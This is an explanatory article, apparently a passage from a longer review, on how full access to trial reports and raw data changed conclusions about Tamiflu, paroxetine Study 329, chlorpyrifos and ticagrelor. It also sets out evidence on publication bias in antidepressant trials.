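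The findings on hospital admissions are harder to reconcile. If 70% of patients had flu and the drug made no difference to the rest, the difference of 1.1 per hundred among infected patients would be about 0.8 per hundred among all patients. Cochrane found 0.15, and 0.8 is at the very edge of its confidence interval. Chance, the choice of trials or inconsistent records of admissions could explain the rest of the gap. Tamiflu's effect on antibodies, which influenced who counted as infected, may also have contributed.

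Each analysis suits a different decision. A doctor who prescribes Tamiflu to anyone with a cough and a fever should expect the average result for all patients. If a patient has tested positive, the result for people with flu is more useful, but a trial can measure that reliably only if investigators confirm the infection before they randomise anyone.

Hurt and Kelly, who favour using the drug in severe flu, found the figures on admissions and antibiotics less convincing than those on symptoms. They noted that the admissions were for any cause and that the trials had no formal criteria for diagnosing chest infections. According to Heneghan's timeline of the dispute, *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, the reviewers also objected in letters to the Lancet that an editorial accompanying the Roche-funded analysis had called it "independent". The timeline also cites a 2014 study which found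 that reviewers with financial conflicts of interest were more likely to present drugs of this class favourably. That is a reason to check such work carefully, but the disagreement here can be seen in the methods and does not depend on anyone's motives.

### Deaths among hospital patients

Claims that Tamiflu saves lives rested mostly on a different group of patients, people hospitalised during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In March 2014, three weeks before the Cochrane review, Muthuri and colleagues published an analysis of 29,234 such patients, using individual records from 78 observational studies in 38 countries. Roche again funded the work. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower for those who received Tamiflu or a similar drug (odds ratio 0.81, 0.70 to 0.93). Adults who started treatment within 48 hours of their first symptoms had half the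 odds of death of untreated adults (0.50, 0.37 to 0.67). ECDC called this "strong evidence".

Mark Jones, a member of the Cochrane team, argued that Muthuri's analysis suffered from immortal time bias. The patients had not been randomised, so the timing of treatment could distort the comparison. If a patient dies on the first day in hospital, before getting the drug, the death is counted in the untreated group. A patient who starts the drug on day three must already have survived the first two days. Crediting those two days to the drug will make even a useless drug seem to save lives.

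In *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza*, the Freiburg statisticians Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016) tested the idea on the British part of the data. They followed 1,391 patients day by day and counted each as untreated until the first dose. Eighty of the patients died in hospital.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths as a share of patients | 55 of 1,028 (5.4%) | 25 of 363 (6.9%) |
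| Days in hospital | 5,765 | 3,170 |
| Deaths per 100 days in hospital | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A smaller share of patients died among those who took the drug than among those who didn't. But when the days treated patients spent waiting for their first dose were counted as days without the drug, the death rate per day was about the same with and without it. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying on any given day, was 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66). Starting the drug early made no clear difference either.

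Treated patients left hospital about three days sooner. Wolkewitz and Schumacher think this explains why a smaller share of them died there, since they faced the daily risk of dying for less time. The shorter stay could be a real benefit, or doctors may have been willing to send treated patients home to finish their tablets but kept untreated patients under observation for longer.

With only 80 deaths, the British data cannot rule out a moderate benefit, but they conflict with the hazard ratio of 0.54 that Muthuri's group reported for the whole data set in reply to critics. Wolkewitz and Schumacher also found that unadjusted mortality in the international data was slightly higher among treated patients (9.7%) than untreated patients (9.2%). Doctors may have treated the sickest patients first, which would hide a benefit, but the claim that the drug saves lives then depends entirely on how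 well the adjustment worked. Wolkewitz and Schumacher called for someone to repeat their analysis on all 29,234 patients.

### Trials and guidelines since 2020

Hurt and Kelly did not expect a randomised trial to settle the question, because they thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo when Tamiflu was standard care for severe flu. Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, had told a parliamentary committee in 2014 that it would be unethical not to run a trial in the next pandemic.

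Researchers came to share Godlee's view. RECOVERY, a British trial known for testing Covid-19 treatments, prepared to test Tamiflu in people in hospital with flu. In its information sheet for staff, RECOVERY (2021) wrote that nobody had yet shown that the drug worked in these patients and that observational studies had produced conflicting results.

The first randomised results for patients in intensive care came from REMAP-CAP, an international trial that tests several treatments at once and checks the results at scheduled points. Its investigators assigned 442 critically ill patients with confirmed flu to five days of Tamiflu (162 patients), ten days (156) or no antiviral (124), according to ContagionLive (2026). On 13 March 2026 the trial's monitoring board stopped the comparison because, in adults, both courses had crossed the threshold for being judged worse than no antiviral. The Communicable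 podcast episode *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?* covers the decision and the controversy that followed. The investigators presented the results in June. They released the full manuscript on 27 July, according to UMC Utrecht, the trial's European sponsor.

Tamiflu "appears to increase the risk of death" in critically ill patients in intensive care, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP* page. The university says Australian intensive care units have been asked to pause its use in these patients while experts review the results.

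A trial of 442 people is fairly small, and trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate it, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But randomisation removes the main weakness of the observational studies, and the investigators had confirmed that the patients had flu. For patients in intensive care, the trial is much better evidence than Muthuri's analysis.

It may not apply to the far larger number of flu patients on ordinary wards, according to ContagionLive. The evidence on these patients still comes from observational studies, and most of it favours the drug. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,073 adults in hospital and found that early treatment was associated with 1.8 fewer deaths per hundred patients after adjustment. CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of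 flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* describes a similar study in which treated children had a 31% lower risk of needing intensive care. These studies have the same weakness as the earlier ones, and Bai and colleagues call for trials to replace them.

Most guidelines do not yet reflect the results of REMAP-CAP. The Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine's *What Have You Done for Me Lately* (2026) summarises the main ones. The WHO's 2024 guideline recommends Tamiflu for severe flu and suggests considering ten days instead of five for the critically ill, though the ten-day course was one of those that did badly in the trial. The CDC recommends the drug as soon as possible for everyone in hospital with suspected or confirmed flu. The Medical Letter's *Antiviral Drugs for Seasonal Influenza* (2026) cites the CDC's summary for doctors as it stood on 22 October, which was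 still the version dated 10 March 2026, three days before the trial stopped.

The files that Roche withheld could not have shown what Tamiflu does in intensive care, because Roche's trials tested it in people well enough to stay at home. But their disclosure weakened the belief that the drug prevented serious illness, which made it easier to argue that doctors could ethically withhold it in a trial.

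### The fraud suit

Jefferson also tried to overturn the American stockpiling decision in court. In 2014 he sued Roche under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money it recovers. Jefferson alleged that Roche had used misleading studies to persuade the government to spend $1.4 billion on Tamiflu, and that a company representative had testified falsely at a legislative hearing.

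Roche asked the federal court in Maryland to dismiss the case. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains Roche's two main arguments in *FCA Suit Alleging Manufacturer Fraudulently Induced HHS to Stockpile $1.4B of Tamiflu* (2020). Roche said that scientists may disagree about a drug without anyone committing fraud. It also pointed to the disclaimers about Tamiflu's effectiveness, which few people had noticed, and said that the government could not have relied on the company's claims because officials had bought the drug despite those disclaimers.

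The court rejected both arguments in September 2020. It held that Jefferson had plausibly alleged a scheme built on false studies, which is more than a scientific disagreement. It also held that a false statement can matter legally if it was capable of influencing the purchase. At this stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish that Roche had misled anyone.

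Jefferson was suing on the government's behalf, but in November 2022 the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying that the government "got what it paid for", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. Roche Holding AG et al*. On 12 July 2023 Jefferson moved to drop the suit and Roche agreed, as Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023) reports. No court decided whether Roche's claims were false.

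The Justice Department's position is evidence against the claim that Roche deceived the American government, though a buyer also has reasons to avoid a trial about whether it wasted $1.4 billion. The position is little evidence of how well the drug works, because the government received the capsules it had ordered whether or not they would have prevented hospital admissions.

### Which claims fell and which decisions changed

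The published claim that lost the most support was that trials had proved Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by more than half. Nobody has shown that the effect is zero, but after 2014 few people outside Roche and the CDC still treated it as established, and the 2023 analysis did not re-establish it. The claim that trials had shown Tamiflu to stop transmission was also overturned, because the household trial could not have shown this. The reduction in pneumonia is still in doubt because it depended on unverified diagnoses.

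The claims that Tamiflu shortens symptoms and prevents flu with symptoms held up, as did the warnings about nausea and vomiting. The estimated reduction in how long symptoms last fell by only about four hours between the Cochrane team's 2012 and 2014 reviews. Full access to the trials therefore changed the conclusions most on rare and loosely defined outcomes, for which the evidence had been weakest.

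Official decisions changed less than the reviewers hoped. Britain's NICE concluded in October 2014 that the review was unlikely to change its recommendations. The same month, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, told Parliament that the trials did not apply to a pandemic and that she would stockpile the drug again. In 2017 an ECDC panel called the existing European recommendations appropriate. The WHO was the clearest exception. Jefferson had asked it to reconsider Tamiflu's place among its essential medicines, and in 2017 it moved the drug from the core list to the complementary list, which is for medicines that need specialist care or facilities. The Australian pause in 2026 was a bigger change for patients, but it followed from a new trial.

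## Summaries contradicted by a study's own records

The reboxetine dispute was mostly about trials that nobody outside Pfizer could read. In other cases, the study had reached a journal or a regulator, but the people who summarised it drew conclusions its records did not support. The best-documented example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil, or Seroxat in Britain) in adolescents.

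SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, ran the trial at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. Between 1994 and 1997, investigators randomised 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (93 patients), the older antidepressant imipramine (95) or a placebo (87). *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". In Brown University's press release *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), Martin Keller called the trial "the first substantial evidence" for a safe and effective antidepressant in this age group.

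No regulator had approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors could still prescribe it. In 2002 they wrote more than two million prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to figures from New York's attorney general cited in Doshi (2015), *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*. The company's marketing had said that Study 329 showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". An FDA officer who reviewed the study in 2002 judged it "a failed trial", because neither of the drugs tested had done significantly better than placebo. As with Tamiflu, the regulator's staff had reached a less favourable conclusion than the one doctors were reading.

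### How the records came out

The first documents emerged through a leak and lawsuits. Healy, a psychiatrist who later helped to re-analyse Study 329, describes an internal company memo that became public at an FDA hearing in February 2004. Its author accepted that neither Study 329 nor another trial had shown paroxetine to work in minors, and proposed publishing the good parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud later that year, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials in children. GSK settled within months by agreeing to post its trial results online, and those results later helped researchers find the heart risks of Avandia.

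Litigation also released drafts and correspondence. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the 2001 article from a summary of the manufacturer's final report, with limited input from the named authors. The published article thanked her for "editorial assistance". The named authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) used the released documents to show that paroxetine had failed on all eight outcomes in the trial's protocol.

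In 2012 GSK paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. A year later Doshi and other researchers started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They asked companies to publish abandoned trials and correct misreported ones, and proposed that outsiders do it if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329. It replied that the 2001 article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not false or misleading.

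By then, GSK had posted the clinical study report and most of its appendices. It also gave a RIAT team the trial's individual participant data and, after some negotiation, about 77,000 pages of completed case report forms. The team could read the forms only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total. It chose those who had left the trial early and eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, with no obvious pattern.

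### Outcomes that were not in the protocol

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, BMJ, 2015) reported efficacy figures that matched those in the company's own report, so the dispute about whether paroxetine worked is almost entirely about which outcomes should count.

| Outcome | Status in the protocol | Paroxetine compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Hamilton depression score | Primary | 10.7 against 9.1 points, not significant |
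| Response (score at least halved, or 8 or below) | Primary | 67% against 55%, not significant |
| Five other measures of depression and functioning | Secondary | None significant |
| Relapse among patients who had responded | Secondary | 49% against 35%, not significant |
| Final Hamilton score of 8 or below | Not listed | Significant |
| Depressed-mood item of the Hamilton scale | Not listed | Significant |
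| Depressed-mood item of a diagnostic interview | Not listed | Significant |
| Clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | Not listed | Significant |

A careful reader could have seen some of this in 2001. Keller and colleagues named the two primary outcomes in their abstract and gave the P values, 0.11 and 0.13, in a table in the article. But they emphasized the four significant measures in the abstract, and only someone with the protocol could tell that these were later additions. One of them, a final score of 8 or below, is half of the protocol's definition of response, and dropping the other half turned a non-significant result into a significant one.

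The company's report covered 28 measures. If these were independent, a drug with no effect would reach significance on at least one about three times in four. Measures of depression in the same patients tend to rise and fall together, so four significant results are much weaker evidence than significant results from four separate trials would be.

According to the company report, the extra measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues asked GSK for the plan several times and never received it. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, ten of the article's 22 authors, replied in January 2016 in *Re*, a letter to the BMJ. They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the measures before the unblinding, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. They also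 pointed out that they had reported the new measures separately from the negative primary outcomes.

That would be a good reason to change a protocol, but the investigators amended theirs only for other purposes. It also doesn't fit the changes they made. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) replied in *Study 329* that two of the four added measures came from the Hamilton scale itself, while none of the secondary outcomes that Keller's team dropped did.

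Keller and colleagues defended the word "effective" partly by arguing that paroxetine worked in adults and that most results in the adolescents also favored the drug. Doctors often reason like this, and it could support a statement that the drug deserved further study, but it does not mean the trial showed that the drug worked.

The re-analysts' word "ineffective" is also a little stronger than their data support. The difference in Hamilton scores was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9, calculated from their standard errors. The protocol had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter to patients, so the trial just about rules out an average benefit of that size, but not a smaller one. The response rates are less conclusive, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 percentage points below placebo's to 26 points above it.

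### Counting suicidal patients

The three accounts of the trial give different numbers of patients who had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Source | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | Risk ratio, paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 (0.6 to 39) |
| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 (0.8 to 52) |
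| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5.1 (1.2 to 23) |

The re-analysis more than doubled the number of suicidal patients on paroxetine but hardly changed the ratio between paroxetine and placebo. The article's figures, five cases against one, already suggested a risk several times higher than on placebo, but a difference between such small counts could easily be chance. The larger counts narrow the confidence interval for the ratio enough to exclude 1.

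Few readers of the article would have noticed the five cases, because Keller and colleagues had reported them as "emotional lability", a term that normally means rapid mood swings. The trial doctors had described suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but the company's coding dictionary classified such events as "emotional lability" and aggression as "hostility".

The article did mention in one place that emotional lability included suicidal thoughts and gestures, but its table of side effects did not list suicide. The re-analysts recoded the doctors' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

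Other choices in the article made the psychiatric harms look smaller:

- Keller and colleagues listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients. Coders could record agitation under any of five terms, including "nervousness" and "anxiety", so a problem affecting one patient in ten might not reach 5% under any of them.
- They grouped psychiatric events with headache and dizziness under "nervous system". This gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two. Without headache and dizziness, which were common in both groups, there were 61 and 15, a ratio of about four.
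- They noted that the treating doctors had attributed only one of the 11 serious adverse events on paroxetine, a headache, to the drug. Such judgements were unreliable. One doctor, who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo, called the event "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had not helped.

Eleven patients had serious adverse events on paroxetine and two on placebo. A later paper gives the paroxetine figure as 11 of 275 patients, or 4%, as quoted in a collection of citations kept by Healthy Skepticism, a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion. But the whole trial had 275 patients, and only 93 of them took paroxetine, so the rate was 12%.

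### What the case report forms added

Le Noury and colleagues concluded that the company's report was enough to re-analyse efficacy, but that studying harms requires the completed case report forms. Their own results only partly support this. The count of 11 suicidal patients came from the report, mainly from an appendix that lists each patient's adverse events in the doctor's words, and from the narratives. Someone with the full report and its appendices could have produced that count without the forms.

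The forms did show that the appendix was incomplete. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team read, the appendix listed 136 of the 159 adverse events in the forms. It missed a similar share on placebo (67 of 77 events listed), so the omissions did little to distort the comparison between the two groups. The forms were more useful for explaining why patients had left the trial. The company had attributed no withdrawals to suicidality during the eight weeks of treatment or the period in which patients came off the drug. The re-analysts attributed the withdrawals of five patients on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo to it.

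Some forms in the Tamiflu trials asked for too little detail about pneumonia. In Study 329, the doctors had usually recorded the important facts, but the company and the authors lost them later when coding and summarising the records.

### The re-analysts' own choices

Recoding adverse events requires judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues made several choices that favoured higher counts. They included events from the one or two weeks in which patients reduced their dose, whereas the company had assigned those events to a later phase of the study. Including them is sensible if stopping paroxetine can itself cause psychiatric symptoms, but it means that the counts of 5 and 11 do not cover exactly the same period.

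The re-analysts also acknowledge that another coder might classify some patients differently, and they name three. If all three were on paroxetine and another coder left them out, the count would be eight against two, and the confidence interval (0.8 to 17) would include 1 again. The statistically clear difference in this one trial is therefore fragile. The re-analysts ran no statistical tests on harms because they thought there was no valid way to interpret them.

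MedDRA, the dictionary used to code adverse events, allows coders to class dizziness as either neurological or cardiovascular. "Restoring Study 329" classed it as cardiovascular, which is largely why it counted 44 cardiovascular events on paroxetine when the company had counted seven. The researchers said that others might do this better, and posted the data so that others could try.

Keller and colleagues accused the team of bias. Jureidini and Healy had both worked as paid or expert advisers to people suing drug companies, including over paroxetine, as the BMJ paper disclosed. Keller's group also objected that the team had read a non-random sample of forms, had used a dictionary that was not available at the time of the trial and had known which drug each patient took. The last objection contradicts the paper, which states that the coders were blinded. The sample of forms does not affect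 the count of suicidal patients, because that came from the report on the whole trial. The objection about the dictionary partly excuses the company's coders, but Keller's group could still have written "suicidal" in the article where the doctors had.

Their best argument was that the re-analysis changed little about the drugs as a class. They cited a pooled FDA analysis of SSRI trials in young people, which found about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drugs (risk ratio 1.96, 1.28 to 2.98). The FDA had warned doctors more than ten years earlier, so *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News predicted little effect on prescribing. The pooled analysis is stronger evidence of harm than 11 patients in one trial, but doctors who read the 2001 article before the warnings had neither the pooled result nor the count of 11.

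### The journal's position

The Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry has never retracted the article. It reviewed the matter after GSK's 2012 settlement and declined to act, according to 1boringoldman (2012), *hide-and-go-seek…*, a blog by one of the later re-analysts. After the BMJ paper, the journal's editor, Andrés Martin, wrote to members that his team had examined the allegations "several times over" and found "no basis for editorial action". The same blog reproduced his letter in 1boringoldman (2015), *aacap and jaacap respond…*.

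On 8 September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who killed themselves after taking paroxetine, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, its first formal warning in 24 years. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes Doshi's complaint that the notice does not specify the concerns. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times.

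A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law, and the judge ruled that he had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The ruling did not address whether the article was accurate. The journal's review was still open when the case ended.

### A pesticide study in rats

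Companies also submit confidential studies to win approval for pesticides. Dow produced chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers used widely on fruit and vegetables. In 1998 a contract laboratory finished a study for Dow on whether the chemical harms the developing brain. The laboratory gave rats 0, 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day during pregnancy and after they gave birth. It measured the brains of some pups at 11 days old and of others as adults.

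The laboratory reported no effects on the brain at the low and middle doses. The pups had smaller brains at the high dose, but their mothers were also ill, so the laboratory blamed poor nutrition. Dow repeated these conclusions in its applications to regulators, most recently in 2015.

A journal article in 2000 summarised the measurements from a study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. In *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) noticed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, seemed shorter in female pups at every dose. They used freedom of information law to get the full study report from a public authority, along with a 2015 report on a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl.

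The raw data included the height of each pup's cerebellum and the weight of its brain. At the low and middle doses, the ratio of height to weight was 8% to 11% lower than in untreated pups, in both sexes. The mothers at these doses were not ill, so poor nutrition could not explain the difference. At the high dose, the cerebellum was 9% to 14% shorter, but the whole brain was lighter by about the same percentage, so the ratio looked almost normal.

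The laboratory had instead averaged the changes across all the brain regions and found the result similar to the change in brain weight, which suggested that no region was especially sensitive. An average can easily hide a change in one region. If one of nine regions shrinks by 10% and the others stay the same, the average falls by only about 1%. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had criticised this method in 2000 as an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", but apparently did not make the company correct it.

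Mie and colleagues chose the cerebellum after seeing that its measurements looked unusual, a milder version of what Keller's team did with its outcomes. One of nine regions may stand out by chance, and there were only six pups of each sex at each dose. The result is still more convincing than most after-the-fact findings because it was highly significant and appeared in both sexes at both doses.

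The full report also contained reasons to distrust the negative results on behaviour. Laboratories have to show they can detect the effects of a substance known to harm the developing brain, but this laboratory had tested lead and found no effect on behaviour. Mie and colleagues add that little chlorpyrifos reaches pups through milk, so exposure fell after birth, when a rat's brain grows fastest. In humans that growth happens mostly before birth.

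In the study of chlorpyrifos-methyl, 40 of the 80 measurements of cerebellum height were missing. The laboratory attributed fewer than half of the gaps to a "technical error at trimming" and did not explain the rest. It wrote that the lack of "these few data points" did not affect its interpretation of the study.

Scientists from Dow, its successor Corteva and the laboratory company Charles River replied in *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019). They disputed several technical points and defended how the laboratories had designed, run and interpreted both studies. Hoberman had also co-written the 2000 article.

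The European Union was already reassessing both chemicals. Experts from the member states and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) discussed them in April 2019, five months after Mie's paper appeared. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), most experts thought that studies of children exposed before birth added to the evidence that chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain. They also took the smaller cerebellum in the rat study seriously, and EFSA could not rule out that the chemical damages DNA. The EU refused to renew either approval in January 2020.

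Mie's paper probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the human studies and the concern about DNA might have been enough without it. The rat finding alone is also weak evidence about the danger of ordinary exposure, since the lowest dose the rats received was 300 times the EU's daily limit of 1 microgram per kilogram. But regulators had been treating the study as evidence that low doses did not harm the developing brain, and the raw data do not support that.

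In this case, the published summary was enough to raise the suspicion, but testing it required the measurements of individual animals in the full report. The EPA had the report for about 20 years and noticed several of its faults.

### Ticagrelor, a case still in dispute

Ticagrelor (Brilinta or Brilique) is an AstraZeneca drug that stops blood clots from forming after a heart attack. Regulators approved it based largely on PLATO, a trial that compared it with an older drug, clopidogrel, in more than 18,000 patients in 43 countries. The investigators reported in 2009 that patients on ticagrelor had fewer heart attacks and deaths from vascular causes.

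Some FDA reviewers had doubts about the PLATO trial of ticagrelor from the start. Hospital doctors first reported possible heart attacks and other events, and a central committee then decided which ones counted. According to *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, a paper critical of the trial, ticagrelor had no significant advantage on the events as the hospitals reported them. Central committees are common in large trials and can make diagnoses more consistent, so a difference between the two counts does not prove bias. But it means the drug's advantage depends on decisions that readers of the published article cannot check.

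Doshi (2024), in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, investigated these doubts for the BMJ after obtaining trial records and unpublished data through a freedom of information request. The investigation found problems in how the trial's data had been reported, according to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial*. In June 2025 the BMJ extended its criticism to two smaller studies that had helped persuade doctors that ticagrelor acts strongly on platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta* reports that the journal found inaccuracies in both. AstraZeneca did not respond to the BMJ's request for comment, according to BMJ Group (2025).

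Two Swedish researchers, Erik Grönqvist and Jonathan Siverskog, defended ticagrelor in *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (Uppsala University, 2025), a response to the 2024 investigation. In a natural experiment, circumstances largely determine who gets a treatment, rather than researchers or a patient's condition. Such evidence can support the use of ticagrelor even if PLATO's records contain serious errors, but it cannot show that the trial's investigators counted events correctly. Checking that would require comparing individual patients' records with the committee's decisions, because the published tables and a company's summary of the trial would not be enough.

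## How often full access changes a conclusion, and in which direction

Tamiflu, reboxetine and Study 329 are not a random sample, because researchers spend years on requests and complaints mostly when they already suspect a problem, and a re-analysis that confirms the published result attracts little attention. Ferran and Nevitt reviewed 13 academic projects that used data from clinical study reports. Most of the projects had changed a conclusion, but Ferran and Nevitt call them a "selective sample" and note that companies disputed some of the methods.

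According to McGauran and colleagues, the mirtazapine reports that IQWiG obtained did not change its preliminary conclusion about the drug's effects. They get far less attention than the famous reboxetine reports from the same assessment. So to estimate how often full access changes a conclusion, researchers have to choose cases without knowing whether it did, for example by taking every drug of one type that a regulator approved in a given period.

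### What the public versions leave out

Wieseler and colleagues at IQWiG compared the documents for 268 trials from 16 drug assessments. They looked for 12 items that a reviewer needs, such as how the investigators randomised patients and how many patients had adverse events. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, results posted in public trial registries on 51%, and journal articles on 46%. But these percentages describe different sets of trials, because IQWiG had articles for many more trials than it had study reports for.

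A second comparison avoided this problem by using only the 101 trials with a full report. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) counted 1,080 outcomes that matter directly to patients. It classed an outcome as complete if a reviewer could use the figures in a meta-analysis.

| Outcome | Complete in the clinical study report | Complete in articles and registries combined |
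|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Patients with any adverse event | 92% | 54% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the disease | 84% | 27% |

Fifteen of the trials had no public version, but they are too few to explain most of the gap. The age of the trials may explain some of it, since companies wrote roughly three quarters of the reports before 2005, when journals began requiring investigators to register trials in advance.

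These figures measure how much the public versions omit, but not whether the omitted results would change a reader's conclusion. If those results resemble the published ones, the conclusion would stay the same.

### Journal articles compared with the regulator's files

Companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials of a new drug to the FDA, so its reviews can serve as a nearly complete list of those trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used these reviews to trace what happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

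| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. Turner's team judged whether each article conveyed a positive result, and other readers might disagree about some of the 11 in the second row. But even if none of those 11 counted as positive, 73% of the published trials would still be positive.

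The team also compared effect sizes, which express the difference between drug and placebo relative to how much patients' scores vary. The published effect was 32% larger than the one in the FDA's files (0.41 against 0.31), and the excess ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs. But the FDA had approved all 12 after seeing the complete results, which suggests that selective publication mostly exaggerated real effects.

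Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article. That article reported a significant benefit, using a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. The share of negative trials openly reported as negative rose from 11% for the older drugs (counted slightly differently than above) to 47% for the newer ones.

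The published effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's files. The exaggeration had halved from 0.10 to 0.05, but as a proportion of the FDA's figure it fell less, from about a third to a fifth. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, and companies had little reason to hide those results. A better sign is that journals had openly reported every trial of the two newest drugs.

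Antidepressant trials are probably an extreme case. The drugs' effects are modest and half the trials fail, so companies have many disappointing results that they might prefer not to publish. Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, found an effect size of 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones, but the unpublished trials covered only two of the eight drugs. Turner and colleagues later described the bias as weaker for antipsychotics than for antidepressants.

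Lisa Bero and colleagues compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 33 new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002. According to *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, an editorial on their work, a quarter of the trials were unpublished, and articles on the others left out a quarter of the main outcomes. Most of the discrepancies favoured the company's drug. McGauran and colleagues cite a similar comparison in which 90 of 99 conclusions were the same in the FDA's review and the article, and the nine that differed all did so in the new drug's favour.

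### Adding the missing results to pooled analyses

Bero's group then asked whether the missing results would change the meta-analyses that doctors rely on. *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials* (Hart, Lundh and Bero, 2012) started with 24 drugs whose FDA reviews contained unpublished results. The group found suitable meta-analyses for nine of them, including three migraine drugs and two antipsychotics, and recalculated 41 estimates of benefit with the FDA's data included.

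The researchers expected the drugs to look worse. Nineteen estimates of benefit fell, 19 rose and three stayed the same. Most changes were small, with a median fall of 11% and a median rise of 13%. All 34 results that had significantly favoured the drug still did so, and four of the other seven became significant. The only estimate of harm, for an eczema cream, became somewhat less favourable to the cream.

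Hart and colleagues measured these changes on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 1 counts as zero effect, and the largest fall was 53%. By the same formula, the reboxetine result that was 115% too high in print fell by 83% when IQWiG added the unpublished trials. The best-known example of publication bias is therefore well outside the range found in a sample that was not chosen because of any scandal.

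Several things help reconcile these results with Turner's. Four of the five estimates for psychiatric drugs fell, by 22% to 53%, which agrees with the antidepressant studies. For the other six drugs, 15 estimates fell and 18 rose. Hart's sample included results for different doses and times, and a journal article may omit some of these to save space. The 41 estimates come from only nine drugs, so they are not independent.

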